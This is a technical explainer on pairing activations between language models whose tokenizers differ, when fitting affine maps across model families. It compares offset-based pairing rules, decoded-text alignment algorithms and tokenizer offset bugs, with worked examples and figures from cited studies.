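# Pairing Activations Across Different Tokenizers When Mapping Between Language Model Families

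## Why activations from two models cannot be paired by position number

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. Two models trained separately compute different activations for the same sentence, but a simple mathematical map can often approximate the activations of one (the target model) fairly well from those of the other (the source model). Researchers fit these maps to learn how similar two models are internally and to reuse tools built for one model in the other.

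Fitting a map between two models requires many pairs of vectors, one from each model, that represent the same text. Two models of one family usually split text into the same tokens, so vectors at the same position form a pair. Models from different families mostly split text into different tokens, so researchers have to choose which source vector to pair with which target vector. If they choose badly, the map is fitted to mismatched pairs, and a low score may reflect the pairing rather than a real difference between the models.

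### Tokens and tokenizers

Before a model processes a text, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which the model reads as single units. Most tokens today are subwords. Common words stay whole, and rare names are split into fragments. The method comes from machine translation, where models once worked with lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any others. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) avoided this limit by using byte pair encoding, an older compression algorithm. The algorithm starts from single symbols, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

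Vocabulary size varies a lot. GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). Developers also set rules that apply before any merging starts. These rules split the raw text into coarse segments called pretokens, and no merge can cross a pretoken boundary, according to *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers. Two developers could therefore train tokenizers on identical text and still get different cuts.

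Tokenizers can split the same number differently. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes how the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits long numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, so 1989 becomes "198" and "9". Qwen's tokenizer uses one token per digit, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). Another rule, in *TokEval*, groups digits from the right, by place value, and would give "1" and "989".

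### What an activation has read

At each token position a transformer, the standard type of language model, keeps one vector that every layer updates. This is the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *NinaXander* (2026), which tries to connect models across architectures, writes the update as

h^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(h^(ℓ−1)).

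The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Layer ℓ adds the output of a function f_ℓ to the stream and passes the sum on. This function transforms the vector at each position and mixes in information from other positions.

In a left-to-right model, each position receives information from earlier positions but not from later ones. The activation at a token therefore depends on all the text up to the end of that token and nothing after it. The number of characters up to that point is the token's end offset. Activations from two models are computed from the same text exactly when their tokens have the same end offset.

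Paired activations must come from positions where both models have processed the same text, but the last token may still differ. At the end of "1989", one model's last token may be " 1989" and the other's "9", so the two streams start from embeddings of different strings. The second model's later layers have to retrieve "198" from an earlier position. This difference probably matters most in the early layers, before much retrieval has happened.

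### Fitting a map on pairs

An affine map is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, y = Wx + b, where x is a source activation and y the target activation that should come out. Some conversion of this kind is necessary even between models of equal width and depth, because training gives each model a coordinate system of its own, as *NinaXander* points out. The usual way to find W and b is least squares. Given pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), one picks the W and b that minimise

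Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖².

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, give the solution for the linear part in closed form. Stack the source activations as rows of a matrix A and the target activations as rows of a matrix B; the best matrix, in their row-vector notation, is A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. (Appending a constant 1 to every row of A takes care of b.)

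Row i of A and row i of B must correspond, but the formula gives a matrix even if they don't. If the rows of B are shuffled, the result is the best fit to the wrong pairs. Csiszárik and colleagues could pair vectors easily because they worked with image networks of identical architecture. They could match the vector at a given row and column of the image grid in one network with the vector at the same row and column in the other. In text, the closest equivalent to a grid location is the token's position number (first, second, third).

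### An example with two tokenizers

In an invented example, two tokenizers split the 16-character text "In 1989 Kowalski" differently. The target tokenizer has a single token for the year with its leading space. The source tokenizer splits off the space and then cuts the digits according to the three-digit rule above.

| Position | Source token | End offset | Source has read | Target token | End offset | Target has read |
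|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In" | 2 | "In" | "In" | 2 | "In" |
| 2 | " " | 3 | "In " | " 1989" | 7 | "In 1989" |
| 3 | "198" | 6 | "In 198" | " Kowal" | 13 | "In 1989 Kowal" |
| 4 | "9" | 7 | "In 1989" | "ski" | 16 | "In 1989 Kowalski" |
| 5 | " Kow" | 11 | "In 1989 Kow" | none | | |
| 6 | "alski" | 16 | "In 1989 Kowalski" | none | | |

Pairing by position number works only for the first token. At position 2, the target has processed the year, while the source has processed only "In ". No map, affine or otherwise, can recover the year from the source activation; at best it can predict what tends to follow "In ". At position 3, the source is still partway through the year, while the target is most of the way through a surname. The gap between their end offsets grows from 4 characters to 7 and then to 9.

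The mismatch continues after the name, even if both tokenizers split the rest of the text identically. The next word is at position 7 in the source and position 5 in the target, and every later pair is off by two tokens. The gap would close only if the target tokenizer happened to split a later word into two more tokens than the source does, and the next disagreement would open it again. In practice, small differences add up. If one tokenizer produces 5% more tokens than the other, then at position 512 the two models are about 24 tokens of text apart.

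The table does contain good pairs. Both tokenizers end a token at characters 2, 7 and 16 (shared boundaries), and at those points the two models have processed the same text. Only the pair at character 2 is in a single row.

### One family, one tokenizer

When both models use the same tokenizer, tokens with the same position number always have the same end offset, so activations can be paired by position. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting. It is a useful reference point because any failures in its mappings can't come from pairing tokens that cover different text.

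Model stitching joins two trained models. The first layers of one model process the text, a small layer converts the result, and the last layers of the other model finish the computation. Both models stay frozen while the small layer is trained. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) traces the technique to Lenc and Vedaldi's 2015 work on image networks. The paper insists on keeping the added layer simple, because a powerful one could learn to turn any representation into any other, and success would then prove little. For transformers, the paper uses a linear function that acts on each token separately, which assumes that the two models have the same tokens.

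Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model in three families: Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). They fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated best with it. For each family they trained two maps together, one in each direction. They minimized the mean squared error between mapped and real activations, plus a penalty when mapping a vector to the other model and back did not return the original. The activations came from 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and excluded special tokens.

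They then ran the joined models on held-out text and measured the next-token loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next. The percentages compare each joined model with the model that supplies its last layers.

| Family | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
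| GPT-2 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models and limited by the weaker model of each pair. That seems right for GPT-2, where small's first layers followed by medium's last layers have a loss of 3.08, almost the same as small alone, so the map adds almost no loss. The explanation doesn't fit Gemma, where the joined model's loss of 3.28 is far worse than that of either original model. Even with perfect pairing, an affine map gives losses between 8% and 39% above the receiving model's own. A cross-family map that falls short by a similar amount therefore doesn't necessarily have a pairing problem.

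The maps also transferred probes and steering vectors between models. A probe is a linear classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. When the larger Pythia model's activations were mapped into the 70-million model's space, a probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on them as a probe trained on the larger model directly. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues moved the Gemma models' activations along a vector that represents a language, to make the models answer in that language without being asked to. Steering the 9-billion model towards German gave 85% German answers with its own vector and 83% with the vector from the 2-billion model. For Greek the figures were 87% and 4%. Languages that are common on the web tended to transfer better. Surprisingly, the transferred vector did much better than the model's own for French,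 with 69% against 9%.

All of this stays within one family and one tokenizer at a time. Chen and colleagues list the cross-family case among the natural follow-ups.

### How to score a map

Explained variance is the most direct score. With ŷᵢ for the mapped source activation and ȳ for the average target activation, it is

1 − Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖².

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always returns the average scores 0. Chen and colleagues moved a sparse autoencoder between models. This tool rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They report the unexplained share, which is 1 minus the score. On Gemma, it rose from 0.21 in the small model, where the autoencoder was trained, to 0.42 in the large one. The 0.42 includes errors from the autoencoder and from both maps. It also reflects a hard limit, because the transferred autoencoder can only write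 to as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

Explained variance has two weaknesses that matter when mapping between model families. It is computed on pairs of activations, so wrong pairs in the test data lower the score of even a good map. It also weights every direction by its variance, whether or not the target model uses that direction. Similarity indices have a related weakness. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers the index, even though the useful information is unchanged. Noise in the target would also lower explained variance, because no map could predict it.

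The next-token loss of the joined model avoids the second weakness because it depends only on how the target's remaining layers use the mapped vectors. The two scores can disagree badly. When Csiszárik and colleagues joined image networks with the least-squares map, accuracy collapsed at several layers, while a map of the same form trained on the joined network's own loss kept it much higher. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) also trains its linear layers between language models on the joined model's loss. Fitting the map this way requires no target activations, and therefore no pairs, but gradients have to pass back through the target's remaining layers. Chen and colleagues avoided this method because they thought it used more computation than necessary.

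A low loss doesn't show that a map reproduces the target model's activations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks joined at layers far apart could still reach high accuracy. They suspect that the trained layer was producing some other input that happened to work, rather than the kind the receiving layers normally get. This concern applies mainly to maps trained on the loss itself, because a map fitted to real target activations has less freedom to produce such inputs.

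Average loss per token also isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers. In the invented example, the target makes four predictions over 16 characters and the source makes six. The joined model can still be compared with the target alone, because both predict the target's tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* notes that several studies compare models without a common vocabulary using bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes.

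The third kind of score measures behaviour, that is, whether the joined or steered model does the right thing. Steering into German is one such test. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps across families by least squares and tested them on exam answers and generated text. They fed the mapped final activations of Qwen2.5-7B into the output layer of Llama3-8B, and the combined model scored 68% on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On their own, Qwen scored 70% and Llama 58%. Mapping in the other direction gave 48%. For free text, they compared the output with that of the original models and had language models and people grade it.

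Such tests come closest to measuring what a map is for, and scoring them requires no paired activations. But they are coarse. The MMLU figures are based on 100 questions, so each has a sampling error of about five percentage points. An answer also counts as correct whenever the model outputs the right letter, even if the map reproduces the rest of the vector poorly.

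## Pairing by character and byte offsets

The invented example had three good pairs, at characters 2, 7 and 16. Finding such pairs in real text requires the end offset of every token in both models and a rule for comparing the offsets. The choice of rule matters for target tokens like " Kowal", which ends at character 13, where no source token ends.

### How a library reports offsets

Many open models come with a tokenizer that runs in Hugging Face's software. *Fast tokenizers' special powers*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, distinguishes slow tokenizers, written in Python, from fast ones, written in Rust. A fast tokenizer records where each token starts and ends in the original text and can return those two positions. With a slow one, researchers have to match tokens to the text another way, such as by comparing the tokens' decoded text with the original.

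The chapter uses the tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model, on a sentence that begins "My name is Sylvain". It splits "Sylvain" into four tokens with the spans (11, 12), (12, 14), (14, 16) and (16, 18). Counting starts at 0, and the second number in each span, the end offset, is the position of the first character after the token. So (12, 14) covers characters 12 and 13, which are "yl".

For "In 1989 Kowalski", the offsets give two lists:

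- target: 2, 7, 13, 16
- source: 2, 3, 6, 7, 11, 16

Both lists increase, so a program can compare them in one pass. For each target token, it moves forward through the source list until it reaches an end offset at least as large as the target's. If the two offsets are equal, the tokens share a boundary. If the source offset is larger, the target token ends inside a source token. The activation at that source token then includes information from text beyond the target token, while the activation before it lacks some of the target token's text.

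### Taking the next source token

Gorbett and Jana accept the activation that has read too much. They pair each target token with the first source token whose end offset is equal to or later than its own. With A for the target model and B for the source model, they write the rule as

j = argmin_k { e_B^k | e_B^k ≥ e_A^i },

where e_A^i is the end offset of target token i and j is the source token it gets.

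In the example, the target tokens ending at 2 and 7 pair with source tokens ending at the same positions. The target tokens ending at 13 and 16 both pair with the source token ending at 16. All four target tokens have a partner, and the rule requires no shared vocabulary. It fails only if the source tokens stop before the target tokens do, for instance because a length limit cut off the source model's input. Gorbett and Jana obtained about 1.55 million pairs from 4,000 MMLU training questions.

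The pair at 13 is bad because the target has read "In 1989 Kowal" and still has to predict "ski", which the source has already read. Gorbett and Jana map the models' final activations, which mainly serve to predict the next token. Their rule would therefore pair the target's prediction of "ski" with the source's prediction of whatever follows the surname. The map can also use the source's information about "ski" to estimate what the target was about to predict. That would raise the score on such pairs, but the advantage disappears when the models generate text, because the source can't read a continuation that doesn't exist yet.

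Sharing one source vector between two target tokens causes a separate problem. A map has one output for each input, so it can't reproduce both target activations, y₃ and y₄. Any map, linear or not, has a total squared error of at least ‖y₃ − y₄‖²/2 on these two pairs, which it reaches by returning the midpoint of y₃ and y₄. Gorbett and Jana report a fitting residual of about 10⁻¹² at every layer they tried. With two different tokenizers and 1.55 million pairs, some sharing is almost certain, so this residual can't be the distance between mapped and real activations. It presumably measures how precisely the solver solved its equations.

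### Stricter and earlier pairs

The strict rule keeps only the shared boundaries:

{ (i, j) : e_A^i = e_B^j }.

In the example this leaves the pairs at 2, 7 and 16, and no activation occurs twice, but " Kowal" has no partner. Merges can't cross pretoken boundaries, which often fall at the edges of words, so the discarded tokens are probably mostly fragments of names, numbers and rare words. A map fitted without these fragments may do worse on them.

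Another option is to take the last source token that ends at or before the target token:

j = argmax_k { e_B^k | e_B^k ≤ e_A^i }.

The target token ending at 13 is now paired with the source token ending at 11, by which point the source model has processed "In 1989 Kow" but not "al". The pair uses no text beyond the end of the target token, so it would be available during generation. This rule can fail at the start of a text. If the source tokenizer encodes the first word as one token and the target tokenizer splits it, the first target token has no earlier source token to pair with.

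| Rule | Source end offsets for targets 2, 7, 13, 16 | Pairs kept | Text read too early | Text missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source token ending at or after the target | 2, 7, 16, 16 | 4 of 4 | "ski", in one pair | none |
| Shared boundaries only | 2, 7, none, 16 | 3 of 4 | none | none |
| Last source token ending at or before the target | 2, 7, 11, 16 | 4 of 4 | none | "al", in one pair |

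The target in this example has the longer tokens. If the two models swap roles, there are six target tokens and four source tokens, and both looser rules get worse. Under Gorbett and Jana's rule, the tokens ending at 3, 6 and 7 all get the activation at " 1989", and " Kow" gets the one at " Kowal". In three of the six pairs, the source token now ends after the target token, by 4, 1 and 2 characters. Even one extra character can reveal a lot, since it turns "198" into "1989". Under the earlier-token rule, three pairs are missing 1, 4 and 4 characters. The strict rule keeps the same three pairs as before, because equality doesn't depend on which model is the source.

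*ACTD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule for distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher's predictions. It matches each student position to the nearest teacher boundary and doesn't allow the matches to run backwards through the text. With the four-token model as the student, the token ending at 13 would get the teacher token ending at 11, two characters away, rather than the one ending at 16, three away. With the six-token model as the student, the mismatches would be 1, 1 and 2 characters long, shorter than under either of the looser rules, but one pair would be missing text and the other two would include later text.

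The strict rule seems the best default for fitting a map, because text is plentiful. When Gorbett and Jana map Qwen2.5-7B to Llama3-8B, each coordinate of the target activation has 3,585 unknowns, one weight for each of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions plus a constant. Their 1.55 million pairs give more than 400 per unknown, and over 200 would remain if the strict rule discarded half of them. The effective number of pairs is smaller, because neighbouring tokens of one text resemble each other. The looser rules are more useful when a joined model needs a mapped vector at every target position while it runs.

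At a shared boundary, both models have processed the same text, but their next tokens can still differ. After "In", the target's next token is " 1989" and the source's is a single space. Both models may represent that a year is coming, but offsets can't correct for the difference near the last layer, where one model predicts a whole year and the other only a space.

### Characters that take several tokens

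Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter or a digit, two for "é", three for most Chinese characters and four for an emoji. Many tokenizers work on these bytes, a technique that Hugging Face's *Components* traces to GPT-2. They need only 256 initial symbols, compared with the more than 130,000 characters in Unicode, and can represent any text without an "unknown" token. They then merge the bytes of common characters into single symbols. A rare character may stay in pieces, so a token can end in the middle of it.

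Libraries can count offsets in characters or in bytes. Hugging Face demonstrates offsets in Python with the sentence "Hello, y'all! How are you 😁 ?", where the emoji has the span (26, 27). A programmer who called the Rust code directly got (26, 30), as described in the forum post *Token Offsets in Rust vs. Python*. Both spans are correct, since the emoji is one character and four bytes. But if one model's offsets are in characters and the other's are in bytes, every token after the emoji is off by three, so the final question mark ends at 29 in characters and at 32 in bytes.

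Measuring token offsets in characters for both models isn't enough if a tokenizer splits an emoji across tokens. For example, the source tokenizer might put the emoji's first three bytes in one token and its last byte in another, while the target tokenizer puts two bytes in each.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| End offsets in bytes | 29, 30 | 28, 30 |
| End offsets in characters, if each piece gets the whole emoji's span | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |

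In bytes, the only shared boundary is at 30. Whole-number character offsets can't mark a position inside the emoji, so the library has to round. If it gives each piece the span of the whole emoji, all four tokens end at 27 and every source piece seems to match every target piece. Gorbett and Jana's formula then has a tie between two source tokens. An argmin function usually returns the first tied entry, which here is the activation computed before the emoji was complete. One remedy is to keep only the last tied token on each side.

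Byte offsets solve the problem only if the software counts the bytes of each token. If it instead converts the character's span to bytes, both pieces get (26, 30) and the tie remains. For byte-level tokenizers, it is safer to turn every token back into its bytes and keep a running total of their lengths. Some libraries, such as tokie, return byte spans directly. Split characters are probably too rare in English prose to affect a map, but they could matter more in Chinese text or in chat messages full of emoji.

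### What shifts offsets without an error message

Wrong offsets rarely cause a crash, because the program still produces pairs.

In BERT's output, spaces belong to no token, so "My" ends at 2 and "name" starts at 3. Byte-level tokenizers usually attach the space to the front of the following word. Qwen's tokenizer includes that space in its spans, and another forum post, *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping*, gives code to remove it. Hugging Face's *Post-processors* describes a library setting, trim_offsets, that also leaves whitespace out of the reported spans. These differences change where a token starts but not where it ends, which is a good reason to compare ends rather than whole spans. The exception is a token made only of spaces, such as the source's second token in the example. Trimming leaves no characters in it, so its reported end could be 2 or 3.

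Some tokenizers also insert a space before the first word of a text. A running total of bytes would count this space, making every end offset one byte too high.

**Unicode normalization.** The same visible text can consist of different characters. The "é" in "café" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, so the word can have four or five characters. Many tokenizers first convert text to a standard form, and some also strip accents or lowercase it. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, offsets have referred to the original text since version 0.9.0 of the library; before that, they referred to the normalized text. Adding up token lengths still gives positions in the normalized text, so each composed accent shifts all later offsets by one character. Normalizing the text before either tokenizer receives it avoids most of these shifts, but if only one tokenizer strips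 accents, one model still reads "café" and the other "cafe", even though the offsets agree.

Tokenizers often add special tokens that aren't in the text, such as markers for its beginning and end. Hugging Face's library gives these the span (0, 0). They don't change the end offsets of ordinary tokens, but they break the comparison. BERT's closing marker puts a 0 at the end of a list that otherwise increases, and under the strict rule it would match the other model's opening marker, which also ends at 0. The simplest fix is to drop special tokens before comparing the lists.

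Instruction-tuned models use a chat template, a fixed conversation format with markers around each message, and the template differs between families. If the software counts offsets from the start of the formatted conversation, the same word has different offsets in the two models, and the gap changes with each message. Counting from the start of each message makes the offsets match. The activations still come from somewhat different inputs, because each model processes its own template along with the messages. If one template adds default instructions that the other lacks, the difference could be large.

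### Faulty and missing offsets

The library can also report wrong offsets. In *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect*, Aflt98 ran the Llama 3.1 tokenizer on "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The tokenizer set each token's end equal to its start, so the first four words had the spans (0, 0), (3, 3), (9, 9) and (15, 15) instead of (0, 3), (3, 9), (9, 15) and (15, 19). In *Unexpected Results from Tokenizer*, justshao showed the same fault in the base version of Llama 3 with a two-word text.

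This is nearly the worst kind of error for pairing. Each token starts where the previous one ends, so the false offsets are all real token boundaries, shifted by one token. With Llama as the source, a target token "The" that ends at 3 would be paired with the activation at " quick", whose context includes one extra word. With Llama as the target, " quick" would be paired with a source activation whose context includes only "The". The strict rule does not protect against this, because the shifted offsets match the other model's boundaries almost as often as the correct ones would.

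The fault didn't affect every token. In an example from *BUGs on offset-mapping*, the two pieces of "Suppose" had correct spans and the tokens after them had empty ones. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tokenizers*, a copy of the library's release notes, lists the repair under version 0.20.1 and connects it with the `ignore_merges` setting. Judging by that name, the error was probably in a shortcut for words stored whole in the vocabulary, which would explain why a word split in two was unaffected. Anyone reusing activations paired with an older version should recompute the offsets.

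Sometimes the library provides no offsets. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes a faster encoding function that skips offset tracking and returns zeros as the offsets for every token. Hugging Face's *Encoding*, in the documentation for the version 1.0 release candidates, lists offsets among the features not yet available in the new Python interface.

When a model generates text, it outputs tokens without their offsets. Adding up the byte lengths of the tokens gives the offsets without tokenizing the text again. Decoding the tokens into text and tokenizing that text doesn't always return the original tokens, as *Return_offsets_mapping when decoding* reports. For example, a model might generate "Kow" and "alski" where its tokenizer would have produced "Kowal" and "ski". The new offsets would then describe tokens that the model never processed.

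Most of these faults are easy to detect. Aflt98 cut the text at the reported spans and got a list of empty strings. The same test on a few hundred tokens from each model would also reveal a mixture of byte and character offsets, provided the sample contains accented letters or emoji. Another check, after removing the special tokens, is that the end offsets never decrease and the last one equals the length of the text. The Llama lists would have failed the length check because they stop at 39 in a 43-character sentence.

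## Matching stretches of decoded text

A program can also pair activations by decoding the tokens back into text and comparing the strings. This method doesn't use the library's offsets, so faulty offsets like those of the Llama tokenizer can't spoil the pairs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, paired activations this way to search for features that one model has and another lacks. They collected 100 million pairs to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and another 100 million to compare GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

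### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm keeps a pointer into each model's token list and repeats these steps until it reaches the end of one list:

1. It moves each pointer past special tokens and tokens made only of whitespace.
2. It decodes the token at each pointer. If the two strings agree after normalization, it pairs the two activations and moves both pointers one token forward.
3. If they disagree, it opens a window at each pointer and adds the next token to the window with the shorter text, comparing again after every addition. Once the texts agree, it pairs the activations at the last token of each window, since only these have read the whole window, and carries on from there.
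4. If it runs out of tokens to add before the windows agree, it stops and returns the pairs it has found so far.

On "In 1989 Kowalski", it goes through these comparisons:

| Source window | Target window | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| "In" | "In" | pairs them (both end at 2) |
| "198", after skipping " " | " 1989" | adds "9" to the source window |
| "1989" | " 1989" | pairs "9" with " 1989" (both end at 7) |
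| " Kow" | " Kowal" | adds "alski" to the source window |
| " Kowalski" | " Kowal" | adds "ski" to the target window |
| " Kowalski" | " Kowalski" | pairs "alski" with "ski" (both end at 16) |

These are the same three pairs that the strict rule gives at the shared boundaries. The two methods give the same pairs for any text if the algorithm skips nothing and every token decodes to exactly its own piece of the text. When two windows start at the same character, their strings match if and only if they also end at the same character. If one window reaches the next shared boundary first, it has the longer text, so the algorithm adds tokens only to the other window until it reaches the boundary too. Neither window can extend past the boundary, and the next two windows both start there.

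A finished window is therefore the stretch of text between two consecutive shared boundaries, with the tokens each model uses for it. A window that is a single token in both models is called one-to-one, and the only one in the example is "In". *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) builds its windows directly from the byte boundaries that both tokenizers share, and averages the activations in each window instead of keeping only the last one.

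### Where skipping and normalization change the result

The third row of the table counts as a match only if normalization removes the space before "1989". Algorithm 1 in Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper does not define the normalization function. If the function kept leading spaces, the source window would always lack the space that the algorithm skipped, and the algorithm would stop with a single pair.

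Removing whitespace at the edges of a window can mispair activations. Suppose one tokenizer has a single token for a full stop followed by a paragraph break, and the other uses two tokens. After normalization, the algorithm pairs the single token with the other tokenizer's full stop and skips the separate paragraph break as whitespace. Only the single token's activation reflects the break, but the algorithm counts the pair as a success. The mismatch is only a few characters long, but a paragraph break probably affects what the model predicts next.

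Skipping also discards good pairs. When both tokenizers have the same token for a line break, the strict rule would keep that pair. A map fitted on the algorithm's pairs is fitted without any activations from such tokens, which could matter for program code, where line breaks and indentation are common.

Characters that take several tokens cause a worse problem. When a token holds only some of a character's bytes, the decoder prints a replacement character (U+FFFD) instead. The source splits the emoji from the byte example into three bytes and one, and the target splits it into two and two. Both first pieces normally decode to one replacement character, so the algorithm matches them, even though the source's piece is one byte longer. The source's leftover byte then decodes to one replacement character and the target's two leftover bytes decode to two. After that the strings can never match,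 and the algorithm leaves the rest of the text unpaired.

### Failures on 1,000 texts

Jiralerspong and Bricken counted failures on 1,000 texts from their data, which mix web pages with chat conversations.

| | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that failed | 8 | 9 |
| Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Wholly or partly in another language than English | 2 | 4 |
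| With special characters | 6 | 8 |
| With non-standard quotation marks | 3 | 6 |
| With emoji | 1 | 4 |

The special characters also included box-drawing symbols and arrows. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain the quotation marks by saying that the tokenizers cut them differently, but that can't be the whole explanation. Both token lists decode to the same text, so the two windows would agree by the end at the latest, wherever the tokenizers cut it. Something must have made the decoded strings differ. The likely cause is the one in the emoji example, where the tokenizers split a character at different bytes, since curly quotation marks, arrows and box-drawing symbols each take three bytes in UTF-8.

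With so few failures, either failure rate could easily halve or double in a new sample. Jiralerspong and Bricken attribute the larger number of emoji failures in the second comparison to the tokenizers' vocabularies, but four failures against one is weak evidence. The evidence that chat texts fail more often than web pages is stronger. If half of the sample was chat, as in the training data, about 1.4% of chat texts failed, compared with between 0.2% and 0.4% of web pages.

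These are rates per text. A failure discards everything after it, so the share of tokens lost depends on where failures occur. If they come halfway through on average, and failing texts are no longer than others, the loss is about 0.4% of tokens. The lost tokens all follow an emoji or a curly quotation mark in certain conversations, so they aren't a random sample. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that similar content occurs in texts that did align, and that 100 million pairs are enough to make up for the rest. This is probably right for a general-purpose map, but anyone who wants a map for Korean chat would need to repeat the count on that kind of text.

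Decoded strings don't record their position in the text, so the algorithm can't tell where to resume and has to drop the rest. *CSD*, a distillation method (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026), combines decoded text with character offsets, which do record position. It finds the windows from the offsets, again by extending whichever side ends earlier. It then decodes both sides and drops only the windows whose texts differ by more than Unicode form or certain kinds of whitespace.

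The text check would also catch the Llama offset error. The wrong offsets would put the other model's "The" in the same window as Llama's "The quick", and the texts would not match. Using offsets with a text check therefore looks like the better design wherever the library can supply offsets.

### Four models at once

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the algorithm to any number of models. They trained one sparse autoencoder for four small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) and also compared the models with linear maps. Training the autoencoder required activations from all four models for the same text. Their version of the algorithm keeps a window for each model and repeatedly extends the one with the shortest text until all four contain the same text. A boundary counts only if all four tokenizers share it, so adding a model can remove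 pairs but can't create any.

Normalization converts variant forms of a character, such as ligatures and full-width letters, to the ordinary form (Unicode NFKC), removes case differences, and collapses whitespace. If a window grows beyond 16 tokens in any model, the program drops the rest of the current chunk of text, a few hundred tokens at most, and starts again on the next chunk. The two-model version has no such cap, so after a failed match it decodes longer and longer windows up to the end of the text.

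Each pair also has an anchor, its character offset in the source text, which allows a fifth model to be added later. The new model's tokenizer splits the same chunks, and the program looks for tokens that fit the stored boundaries. Suppose all four original tokenizers split the surname into " Kowal" and "ski", but the new one has a single token for " Kowalski". The boundary at 13 then has no counterpart in the new model, so the program leaves that position out of the new model's training. The original activations don't change, so nobody has to rerun the first four models. Ognev and colleagues added three models this way, including Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture. The new model also needs correct offsets, so the checks from the previous section apply to it.

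To measure coverage, the alignment was rerun on 11,505 chunks of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English educational web pages. Of these, 11,496 (99.92%) aligned to the end. They produced 4.0 million windows, 93.0% of which were a single token in all four models. Only 168 windows took eight or more tokens in at least one model, and 136 of those were strings of digits such as ISBNs and timestamps.

One-to-one windows make up 93.0% of all windows but only about 85% to 87% of each model's tokens, because the other windows contain more tokens each. The token share is 93.0% multiplied by the ratio of windows to tokens, which was 91.1% to 93.3% depending on the model. Most of the remaining tokens are in longer windows, which still yield one pair each. Special tokens and whitespace make up 1.9% to 3.4%, and the text dropped after failures only 0.05%.

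All nine failures hit the cap of 16 tokens. Seven came from non-Latin scripts (five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word with vowel points and a Lao royal name), where some tokenizers split characters into bytes. The other two were 17-digit strings in DOIs, the identifiers of scholarly articles. Ognev and colleagues point out that Qwen3 and Gemma use one token per digit, so 17 digits exceed the cap.

But a tokenizer with one token per digit has a boundary after every digit, so it can't prevent a match on its own. The other two tokenizers must also have had no shared boundary inside the number. That would happen if one grouped digits in threes from the left and the other from the right. In a 17-digit number, the first would end tokens after digits 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 17, and the second after 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17, so they would share a boundary only at the end. A slightly higher cap would have let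 both numbers match.

### Mathematics, code and other languages

English web pages are an easy case. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, measured coverage on mathematics and programming answers, which contain far more digits and symbols. In their experiments, a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher's predictions for them. For each pair of models, they split 51,200 answers with both tokenizers and counted the tokens in one-to-one windows. The table also gives the vocabulary overlap, the number of token strings in both vocabularies divided by the number in at least one.

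| Teacher and student | Vocabulary overlap | Student tokens in one-to-one windows | Teacher tokens in one-to-one windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B | 64.3% | 93.6% | 85.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B and Phi-4-mini | 39.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9% | 85.6% | 82.8% |

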